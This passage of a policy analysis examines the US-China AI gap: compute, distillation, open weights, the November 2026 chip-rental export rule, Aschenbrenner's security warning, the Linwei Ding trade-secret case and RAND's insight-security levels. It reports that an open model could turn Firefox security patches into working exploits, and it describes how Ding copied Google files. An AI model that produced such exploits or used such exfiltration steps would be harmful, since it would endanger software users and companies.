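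Hiring doesn't clearly favour Chinese companies either. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, about twice as much as at DeepSeek after allowing for living costs. Qian puts Chinese pay at about an eighth of the American level. Some prominent researchers have gone back to China, including Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin. Yet of 100 Chinese-born or Chinese-trained AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. A single returning researcher can bring valuable knowledge, but the overall flow of talent still favours the United States.

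Ideas spread more easily than people do. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, with little public information to work from. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which more runners attempted in earnest once someone had shown it was possible. Even so, a company that learned a rival's method on the day of release might need three months for a new training run, while the rival kept improving. American companies can also read Chinese papers and examine open weights, so copying ideas helps both sides, while distillation mainly helps the follower. Epoch AI considers distillation the most convincing of the explanations.

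Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, and that GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, took 6.6 × 10^25, or about 11 times as many. K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5 scored 150.0. If methods across the field improve three- to sixfold a year, ordinary progress between the two releases explains a factor of about 2. The remaining factor of 5 or 6 has to come from K2.5's slightly lower score, Moonshot's own methods, distillation, or errors in the GPT-5 estimate, which Epoch AI labels speculative.

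Epoch AI concludes that companies with a tenth of the compute probably can't make up the whole difference. It thinks the capability gap has stayed fairly constant because the ratio of compute has too. It doesn't expect the difference in compute to shrink much over the next two or three years, and thinks it could grow as American companies build data centres with millions of chips. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.AI, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be widening.

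### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights loses sales, because any cloud company can then run the model and charge less. Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for one version of V4, while the cheapest outside provider charged $0.18. A developer with few chips loses fewer sales, since it could not have served all those customers itself. Foreign cloud companies can run its model on chips that American rules keep out of China.

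Open weights also help a little-known company win users abroad. Customers can run the model on their own computers without sending data to its developer, which may reassure those who would not trust a Chinese service. According to Technically's *What's going on with open weight models*, people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times by March 2026. Qwen was also the basis for 70 percent of the models that developers made from existing ones between late 2023 and March 2026. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, use of the top Chinese companies' models tripled in June 2026, while use of the leading American companies' models grew by two-thirds.

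Domestic competition also pushed Chinese developers towards open release. Baidu had favoured closed models but released ERNIE 4.5 openly, citing DeepSeek's example. The Chinese government has also encouraged open release. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the State Council called for supporting open-source communities and urged universities to give students credit for contributing to them.

Popularity has not brought open models much money, however. Closed models earned 96 percent of model revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to Linux Foundation figures cited by Tom's Hardware. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert argues that the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. He also expects closed companies to gain an advantage by training their models directly on users' feedback, which developers cannot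 easily collect when other companies run their models.

Some Chinese companies are becoming less open. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen3-Max private in September 2025, and Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that the company was moving further towards closed releases. In November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without publishing its weights, Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Beijing may also be moving towards a tiered policy that would treat some models differently from others. If the best Chinese models become closed, the measured gap between open and closed models could widen even if Chinese developers have not fallen further behind.

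### What free models do to secrets

In early December 2026, when Claude Fable 5.1 was about three months old, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which equaled it on the Progress Index. Someone who stole Fable 5.1's weights would have gained little that K3.1 Pro did not already offer, and would have found few buyers for them. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore protects much less of its developer's lead once the model is older than the time by which open models trail closed ones.

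How soon that happens depends on what the thief wants. Across all of CAISI's public and private tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind, so a stolen American model might stay useful for most of a year for work like that in the tests. For hacking, the figure would be six or seven months. Open models can already do serious damage there. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Guarding an older American model with similar skills would do little to stop criminals who can download GLM-5.3.

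Many people who can download a large model can't run it. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's listed setup for serving it needs 64 or more AI chips. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the best closed model. A thief would have the same difficulty running a stolen model of Kimi K3's size, so the hardware requirement does not make a stolen model much more attractive than a free one.

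Secret methods can keep their value longer than secret weights. Moonshot may have matched Fable 5.1 by using a larger network and training on Claude's answers, without learning how Anthropic trained Fable 5.1. If so, Anthropic's methods could still improve Moonshot's next model, even though Fable 5.1's weights would no longer be of much use to Moonshot.

A developer with a limited security budget therefore has the most to gain from protecting unreleased models and methods that its rivals have not yet matched. The public gap between open and closed models is only a lower limit on how long keeping these secret might be useful.

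### How large a lead is enough?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Qian quotes, Dario Amodei argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If they slow down by more, Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them. He therefore wants to keep the lead "as large as possible", so that American companies could slow down without being overtaken.

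If American companies with a six-month lead stopped while China continued at its usual pace, China would catch up in six months. If the American companies slowed to half speed, it would take a year. With a three-month lead, both periods would be half as long, so it matters a great deal in practice whether one uses Raschka's figure or CAISI's. The calculation assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. To the extent that Chinese companies copy American ideas and outputs, an American slowdown would slow them too, and the lead would last longer.

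Qian replied in December 2026 that no gap will ever feel large enough. Chinese models have consistently tested months behind American ones, yet people in Washington keep saying that China is catching up. Qian argues that they are reacting to China's other supposed advantages, many of which matter little at the frontier. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't replace missing chips. China's advantage in data is also doubtful, because Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of web content and developers in both countries train on much the same, mostly Western, internet. Qian expects that as long as such fears persist, people will keep using "get ahead first" as an argument against slowing down.

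Qian may be right about the politics, but a longer lead would still give American companies more time if they did decide to slow down. The weakness in Amodei's position is that "as large as possible" does not specify when the slowdown should begin. A government could set that point in advance, for instance at a lead of eight months, but it would also have to choose which tests to measure the lead with, since DeepSeek V4 Pro was two months behind on one set and eight on another.

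## The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers

Since 2022 the United States has restricted which chips Chinese companies can buy, but until recently they could rent the same chips in other countries with few obstacles. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for rentals above a fairly low limit. If chips are the main thing Chinese developers lack, their models should now start to fall further behind.

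### Four years of chip controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sets most American export controls. In late August 2022 it notified the chip designers Nvidia and AMD of limits on their exports, and on 7 October it issued general controls on advanced chips and chipmaking for China, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). In October 2023 the bureau closed the gap that had let Nvidia keep selling the H800, by basing the controls on computing performance relative to chip size instead of data transfer speed, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). It also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop buyers from routing chips through them to China.

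Poor enforcement undid some of this. Heim's RAND commentary says the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million chip dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) for Huawei, which had ordered them through another Chinese company. He estimates that they gave China as much computing power as a million H100s. In December 2024 the United States added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that keeps an AI chip supplied with data. The plan had leaked in July, and Heim says Chinese companies used the warning to stockpile several years' supply.

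The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled exports of advanced model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security loosened the controls on China itself. In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the bureau dropped its presumption that it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and said it would judge each application on its merits. The Institute for Progress (2026), an American think tank, estimated that this could allow up to a million chips into China, with about four times the computing power that China could manufacture that year. But Chinese officials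 told some companies to buy only what they needed, and in November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping H200s to China, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

### Who needs a licence

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists three ways a Chinese company could still use advanced chips: rent them abroad, have someone divert them through a third country, or design its own and have a foreign factory make them. The November rule tightens controls on all three, but its main change concerns renting.

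Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips or servers to any foreign data centre if they know it provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The limit also covers customers from Macau and other countries under American arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran. A Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries count as Chinese.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 15,832 units (1,979 × 8). A data center would therefore exceed the limit with 758 H100s or 334 of the newer B200s.

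That is very little for a leading developer. At the efficiency DeepSeek achieved with V3, a company that rented just under 758 H100s could repeat V3's pre-training in about five months. Kimi K2.5 would take over eight months, and a model with GPT-5's estimated training compute would take about eight years. A developer could presumably still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres to run experiments and serve customers. But it couldn't join them into one large cluster, because the rule adds together data centres that work as a single system.

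The rule also applies to chips already abroad. If a data centre in Malaysia starts to provide Chinese customers with more computing power than the rule permits, its operator needs a licence, even if another company imported the chips. Operators that already exceeded the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chip sellers must collect evidence of how a data centre checks its customers and their ownership. If the data centre refuses to provide it, the bureau presumes that the seller knows of a violation.

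Data centers that provide compute only for recommending products or content are exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement. Separately, exporters need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any purpose, unless the recipient belongs to an American company.

Several things could weaken the rule. Its text does not cover data centres inside the United States. Industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese companies were looking for American and European data centres they could use through local firms with no obvious ties to China (*China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, carried in Hindustan Times). The bureau will also decide each application separately, so the rule's effect depends on how many licences it grants.

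The rule's legal authority is also uncertain. WilmerHale points out that the bureau had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, and had supported a bill to let it regulate this. According to Anthropic, the House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate never did. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the bureau now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered chips exported for a data centre where a Chinese company used more than half of the compute.

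The November rule tightened export controls on chips, but it also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The repeal probably makes little difference to the theft of weights, since thieves would ignore a licence requirement.

### The size of the compute deficit

Estimates of Chinese developers' dependence on rented chips range from about a fifth to nearly a third of their AI compute. 정 (2026), in *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*, a South Korean news report, gives figures that the Institute for Progress published in October. The institute attributed about 24 percent of China's AI compute to renting and 22 percent to smuggled American chips. It expected that, without a new rule, China's total compute would grow from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s at the end of 2026 to 8.8 million a year later, and the rented part from 1 million to 2.8 million.

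If the rule stopped all renting and nothing replaced it, China would therefore have about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, a third less than expected but still more than at the end of 2026. If the loss were spread evenly over all developers, it would delay them by only about two months, assuming as before that effective compute grows 12-fold a year. But some companies would lose more than others because they rent most of the chips they use for training, and many rented chips are newer than anything they can legally buy.

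China's own factories cannot fill the gap soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make chips equivalent to 23 million H100s. That puts Huawei's output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also put the share at 4 percent for 2026, and projected that it would fall to 2 percent in 2027 even if Huawei doubled the number of chips it made. Anthropic used the same two percentages in its May 2026 essay.

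David Feith's testimony, published by the Hudson Institute in June 2026, put Huawei's output at only 1 to 2 percent of total American production. The table gives these and other estimates in the same form. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts chips without adjusting for their quality.

| Estimate | What it compares | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Number of AI chips available, end of 2025 | 3-fold |
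| Heim, for RAND | Total compute, spring 2025 | About 10-fold |
| Study cited by Anthropic | Compute available if the US tightens its controls | About 11-fold |
| Epoch AI | Nvidia's output and Huawei's, 2026 | 26-fold |
| Institute for Progress | Compute produced in 2026, with no exports to China or smuggling | 21- to 49-fold |
| Institute for Progress, cited by Feith | American output and Huawei's, 2026 | 43- to 111-fold |

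The smaller figures mostly compare the compute each country can use, and the larger ones compare what each produces. The difference is large because China gets so much of its compute from foreign chips, which it has bought, smuggled or rented. Foreign chips are also the part of its supply that export controls can affect. The Institute for Progress estimated that unrestricted sales of H200s could reduce the American advantage in new compute from at least 21-fold to between 1.2- and 6.7-fold.

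Money limits Chinese companies as well. The bank UBS estimated that China's leading internet companies spent about $57 billion on capital investment in 2025, roughly a tenth as much as their American counterparts. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion over three years. Alibaba has since sped up its spending, investing $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Even without export controls, Chinese companies would probably have far less compute than American ones.

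The controls also reduce how much computing speed a dollar buys. If Huawei's best chip costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, Nvidia's B300 provides 3.4 times as much computing speed per dollar. A company that could buy only Huawei chips and had a tenth of an American rival's budget would get about a thirtieth of the rival's computing speed. But the two chips offer about the same value for inference tasks that depend more on how fast a chip can read its memory.

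### Delays at Moonshot and Z.AI

Moonshot trains its models on rented chips and prefers overseas providers. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person with knowledge of the company told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that Moonshot expected the six-month gap between releases to grow to 12 months or more if it lost all its overseas compute. Chinese data centres could not make up the shortfall, and Kimi K4 might not come out until about mid-2027.

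If K4 comes out six months late while American companies continue at their usual pace, Moonshot will be about six months further behind just before the release than it would have been on schedule. It could narrow that gap with smaller updates, as it did with K3.1 Pro. It has also tried to rent more compute in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

Z.AI's GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion weights, was already late. One of Reuters' sources said the new rule could push its release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The company says its smaller GLM-5.4, with 750 billion weights, performs as well as models three or four times its size. If so, a better design made up for some of the compute Z.AI lacked.

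These reports suggest that chips matter a lot to both companies, but they do not yet measure the rule's effect. Moonshot's 12-month figure is a forecast for a complete cut-off, which had not happened, and GLM-5.5 fell behind schedule before the rule could have had much effect. Reuters' sources also blamed the delays on tighter safeguards against distillation, which came in the same months.

The effects of the two measures are hard to separate because each makes the other harder on developers. A developer that can no longer distill needs more chips for its own reinforcement learning just when it has fewer.

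Comparing DeepSeek with Moonshot should help separate the rule's effect from that of the safeguards against distillation. The safeguards affect both companies, but the rule should affect DeepSeek less than it affects Moonshot, because DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips. If Moonshot falls behind and DeepSeek does not, lost compute is the more likely cause. If both slow down equally, the safeguards become a better explanation, although DeepSeek's switch to unfamiliar chips could also delay it.

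The timing of any slowdown would also help show its cause. Data centres that already served Chinese customers could continue until mid-February 2027, so delays before then have more to do with distillation or with cancelled plans for new chips. Researchers could also compare Chinese companies' base models, before post-training, with their finished ones. A shortage of chips should make base models smaller or less thoroughly trained, whereas a loss of teacher models should mainly weaken the reasoning and practical skills that developers add in post-training. Finally, if the bureau licensed a data centre to serve one Chinese developer, and that company's releases then returned to schedule while its rivals' did not, chips would have been the main problem.

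Remarks by Chinese researchers in January 2026 are less affected by this confusion, because they came before most of the crackdown on distillation. Tang Jie of Z.AI gave his warning about a widening gap at a conference in Beijing that month, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint. His company had just sold shares to the public, so he had little reason to exaggerate its difficulties. Justin Lin, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that any Chinese company would overtake OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years at 20 percent or less. He said American companies used huge amounts of compute for research, while Alibaba used most of its compute to serve customers. Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI to lead Tencent's AI work, called chip manufacturing the main bottleneck.

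But the same report cites an Epoch AI estimate that the gap had recently narrowed to as little as four months, from an average of seven. Chinese companies were keeping up despite a shortage of chips. Compute may matter less than the executives thought, or distillation and published methods may have been hiding the effect of the shortage. The November rule and the safeguards together will test the second explanation, but it will not be possible to tell how much either would have achieved alone.

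### One good laboratory or many factories

Heim thinks total capacity matters more than the best single model, and compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with one production line can make an excellent flagship product, but it has higher unit costs and can try fewer new products than a competitor with ten factories. By the same reasoning, a shortage of chips also limits how many companies can work at the frontier and how much AI a country can sell abroad.

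Lin's remark about serving customers supports this argument, since Alibaba had a competitive model but little compute left for research. The effect on the rest of the Chinese economy is less clear. Jia Zijian, the founder of a company that uses AI in education, told AFP that the new restrictions had barely affected firms like his, because few of them train their own models and those that do don't need the best chips. He said this only days after the rule took effect. Under Heim's argument, such firms will notice the shortage later if they want to run many more copies of a model than China's chips can support.

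CSIS argues that China needs only to give one laboratory enough chips to match the best American models, so national totals are the wrong measure. It judged that China could already build clusters of 100,000 chips, the size used for the largest American training runs at the time, and could keep up as clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000 chips.

This year's figures support CSIS for now. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would use about 2 percent of China's AI compute. If it ran as efficiently as DeepSeek's much smaller cluster, it could supply GPT-5's estimated training compute in about three weeks. China therefore has enough chips for a final training run of that size, though a lab also needs compute for the experiments before it.

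But Chinese companies don't pool their chips. The AI Futures Project estimated that DeepSeek had barely 1 percent of the world's advanced compute, compared with 5 to 10 percent for OpenAI and about 15 percent for Google. If the government combined two-thirds of China's chips in one project, that project would have about 10 percent of the world's advanced compute and could rival a leading American company. The government would have to take those chips from companies that need them to serve customers, and get several kinds of chip to work together.

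China has several large clusters of smuggled chips at home, but insiders told the Wall Street Journal that these fall far short of what its developers need. Renting overseas offered an easier way to use many modern chips in one place. The November rule is meant to restrict Chinese companies' access to the large clusters that matter most for training, while still letting them rent small amounts of computing power.

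CSIS itself doubts that concentration can work for long. It expects a single frontier model to require millions of chips by 2030, if current trends continue. Collecting that many from smugglers, older stockpiles and Chinese factories would be much harder than collecting 100,000.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese chips

Critics argue that export controls encourage China to build a chip industry that doesn't need American products. The November rule has already changed companies' plans. Tencent was considering moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and related hardware to Chinese suppliers, and Alibaba and ByteDance were making similar changes, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (over $4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. Alibaba's chief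 executive said the company was training its next Qwen models on chips of its own design, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. One analyst quoted there expects the shift to become irreversible once Chinese hardware and software work well together.

More customers will not help Huawei much while factories cannot make enough of its chips. Its best chip in 2026, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. According to Epoch AI, memory is the main limit on Huawei's production. Half of the chips Huawei expects to produce in 2026 use a slower kind of memory, and another 430,000 depend on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled in. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then had to rely only on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of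 Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied that year, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use Samsung's and TSMC's factories. The critics have a better case over the long term, because the money Chinese companies now spend at home can pay for new factories and better software. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2028, but thinks Huawei's chips will still be three to four years behind Nvidia's in 2030.

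DeepSeek's V5 will be an important test of the quality of Chinese chips. In 2025 DeepSeek tried chips from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers for an earlier flagship model, found the results unacceptable, and used Nvidia chips for some of the training. If V5 is trained mainly on Huawei chips and matches its competitors, it will show that Chinese chips are good enough to train a leading model, though not that China can make enough of them.

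### Could the lead grow to 12 to 24 months?

Anthropic predicted in May 2026 that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they acted quickly to stop chip smuggling and chip rentals abroad, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, and prevent distillation. The November rule carries out one of these recommendations.

The lower figure is plausible. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, an 11-fold disadvantage in compute amounts to a lag of almost 12 months, even for a developer that knows all the leader's methods. A 24-month lag would require a 144-fold disadvantage in effective compute. With 11 times less compute, Chinese developers would be that far behind only if their methods were also about 13 times less efficient, which means more than two years out of date if methods improve threefold a year. A 24-month lag therefore seems unlikely while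 researchers keep publishing and changing jobs, unless the compute gap grows well beyond 11-fold.

Even the lower figure would be a change from recent experience, since 16 times as much compute has given the United States a lead of little more than half a year. Anthropic's forecast depends heavily on stopping both distillation and smuggling, since smuggled chips supply nearly as much of China's compute as rented ones did. The United States had eight export control officers abroad in 2025 and plans to have 20 by the end of 2026. It hopes to have 65 a year later, if Congress provides the money.

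## Guarding algorithmic insights: Aschenbrenner's warning, the Ding case and RAND's plan

Export controls restrict chips, but an engineer can carry a method abroad in documents or in their head. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that such leaks mattered more than the chip rules, and that American AI companies should guard their methods as closely as the military guards submarine blueprints. The case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied more than a thousand internal files, gives some idea of how know-how leaks and what it is worth to the person who takes it. RAND has since worked out what it would take to prevent such leaks.

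### Aschenbrenner's warning

Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that American laboratories were then inventing the key methods for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do intellectual work about as well as people. He said these methods would soon matter more than having 10 or 100 times as many chips. He warned that without much better security, the laboratories would leak the methods to China within 12 to 24 months, so by June 2026 at the latest.

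Aschenbrenner thought developers were close to finding the key methods because they were running out of text to train on. Once they hit this "data wall", even far more compute would not produce a better model, so they would need new methods, such as reinforcement learning or training on text that models had written. Since developers can find a method years before they finish a model that uses it, he wanted companies to secure their methods long before they needed to secure their weights.

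Aschenbrenner was right that a major discovery was near, since OpenAI announced o1 three months after his essay came out. But important discoveries have probably continued, because OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen faster since early 2026. A rival that stole every American method in 2025 would have had to keep stealing to keep up, so his warning that the damage would soon be irreversible looks exaggerated.

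Aschenbrenner got the figures of 10 and 100 by extending a trend. He assumed that better methods improved efficiency about 3.2-fold a year (half an order of magnitude), with further gains from post-training. At 3.2-fold a year, a tenfold advantage takes two years to build and a hundredfold advantage takes four. He was therefore predicting that Chinese researchers would fall two to four years behind if they could not steal American methods, or somewhat less if post-training sped up progress.

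The measured difference has been much smaller. Epoch AI judged in January 2025 that DeepSeek was about six months behind in efficiency, which is less than a twofold disadvantage if methods improve threefold a year. Aschenbrenner also argued that export controls only about tripled Chinese developers' compute costs, and that the secrets leaking to them were worth at least that much. Nvidia's best chips do provide roughly three times as much computing speed per dollar as Huawei's best, but Chinese developers also lack money and chips, which makes their total disadvantage in compute closer to tenfold.

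It is harder to establish whether the methods leaked on schedule. The Chinese company DeepSeek had the most important new method within eight months, when it released R1, but it seems to have developed it mainly through its own research and what it learned from OpenAI's announcement of o1. Aschenbrenner's essay quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was already downloading all American AI research every night. Nothing made public in the DeepSeek or Ding cases shows a Chinese developer stealing the training recipe of a leading American model.

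The small gap between the two countries' models also doesn't show whether Chinese companies stole American methods or rediscovered them within a few months, because they would trail by a similar amount either way. Better security would lengthen the American lead considerably only if the companies had relied on theft.

### How much insiders know

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck and Anders estimated the value of inside knowledge for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Buck, an outside researcher with many industry contacts, asked himself how many months of foresight would be as useful to him as a job at a leading AI company. His best guess was 2.5 months, close to the typical answer from the AI company employees he asked.

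Buck was judging how useful the information would be for making AI safe. A competitor would care more about efficiency, which he considers less relevant to safety. But he and Anders also argue that companies don't have much "secret sauce" of any kind, because open-weight models are not far behind even though their developers have less compute and worse data. They acknowledge that distillation probably makes those developers' methods look better than they are. If the 2.5-month figure were right for methods in general, a complete leak would shorten the American lead by only about one month, assuming methods improve threefold a year and compute grows fourfold.

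Their examples suggest that some secrets last much longer than others. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling rule before DeepMind published it, so DeepMind didn't have it to itself for long. OpenAI kept o1 secret for longer. The project existed as Q* by November 2023, ten months before o1 was announced, and R1 appeared four months after the announcement. If the shift to reasoning was eventually worth about a tenfold increase in compute, this one method may have given OpenAI the advantage that Aschenbrenner predicted, but for 14 months at most, and early versions were presumably worth less.

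Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew how to do this. If so, OpenAI underestimated its most valuable secret. A company can't easily decide how much to spend guarding a method when it doesn't know what its rivals have found.

### How Ding took the files

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helped graphics processing units (GPUs) run AI programs efficiently. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) dates his first upload to 21 May 2022. He pasted internal documents into the notes application on his company laptop, saved the notes as PDF files, and uploaded them to a personal account. Within a month, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu had offered him a job as chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, and had copied more than 1,000 files. He did not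 tell Google about either company.

Google logged file transfers, restricted network access for employees who travelled to China, and raised an alarm if someone's entry badge and network login were in different places. None of these measures exposed the copying for a year and a half. Google noticed only in December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything.

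He kept his network access for another three weeks. Then Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing, searched his past activity and found the earlier uploads. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge on three days when he was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. Aschenbrenner, who thought Google probably had the best security of any AI company, said Ding was caught only because he was careless in other ways, and the indictment largely supports that claim.

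Prosecutors counted 1,255 copied documents totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that they presented 105 of these as trade secrets. In January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called the verdict the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

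On 20 August, less than seven months after Ding was convicted of economic espionage, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned those convictions. Economic espionage requires intending to benefit a foreign government, or at least knowing that the theft will do so, and Chhabria ruled that prosecutors had proved neither, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Prosecutors had based the theft charges on uploads up to April 2023, but their evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dated from September to December. Chhabria wrote that by then Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

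The theft convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*. Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years, as Atkins (2026) reported in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*. The government is appealing the espionage acquittal, and Ding is appealing his conviction.

The State Department also sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies in October. One of the four is MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that the department says gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies having invested.

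Less than a year in prison may not deter someone who hopes to get rich from a start-up. Even that sentence depended partly on how well Google had guarded the files, because American law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Ding's lawyers argued that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that Google labelled its confidential files inconsistently. The jury was not persuaded, but the same argument might succeed if a company had looser controls.

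### What the files were worth without Google

Many of the files described Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the AI chips it designs for itself. They covered the chips' instruction sets and internal specifications, and the software that makes thousands of them work together. To use these designs, a start-up without TPUs would have had to design a similar chip and find a factory to make it. An established chip designer such as Huawei could have learned more, particularly from how Google connects its chips, but would still have needed years to apply those lessons to a new product.

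The files on GPU systems and on the software that distributes work across a data centre were easier to apply elsewhere. Chinese companies own many Nvidia chips, and since Huawei's chips are weaker, its customers have to connect more of them. Zhisuan planned to sell software for this purpose. Prosecutors said the documents let Ding skip large parts of the design work for an AI supercomputer. His lawyers replied that he had never used, shared or tried to sell them.

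Ding's lawyers said in a court filing, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, that Zhisuan no longer operates. Little can be inferred about the files from its failure, since Ding was under investigation within months of founding it. Even without the investigation, he would have struggled, because Google's software runs on machines that Google designed, and the engineers who maintain it know many things they have never written down, such as which faults are common and which shortcuts are safe. A rival can usually get this tacit knowledge only by hiring the people or repeating the work.

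Ding had some of that knowledge, but probably not enough. The Wire China describes him as a mid-level engineer and reports that he told investors at the conference he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build computing systems with tens of thousands of AI chips. Prosecutors said that when investors asked for more technical detail, he copied more documents (Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*). He apparently couldn't answer their questions from memory. No engineer knows every part of such a large system, so a competitor would need several engineers as well as the documents to reproduce it.

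The Ding case supports Aschenbrenner's view that stealing from an AI company was easy. But the charges did not concern how Google trains its Gemini models, so the case provides no evidence about how much a stolen training method would be worth.

### RAND's five levels of protection

In July 2026, RAND published a study of how to guard algorithmic insights, based partly on the judgements of 20 experts in security and AI research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that a company can keep its weights on a few secure servers and forbid anyone to copy them to a laptop, but it can't do the same with methods, because researchers need them in their code, documents and conversations. The most valuable ideas aren't necessarily the hardest to steal. For example, someone could have given away the central idea of the transformer in a phone call.

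The study lists 44 ways to steal an insight. Six of them were not on RAND's earlier list for model weights, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing secrets out of employees in conversation, and exploiting what former employees know. The experts worried more about people than about hacking, and thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and departing staff.

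Each of the five insight security levels (ISLs) is meant to stop the same class of attacker as the corresponding level for weights, and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Typical measures | Effect on researchers |
|---|---|---|
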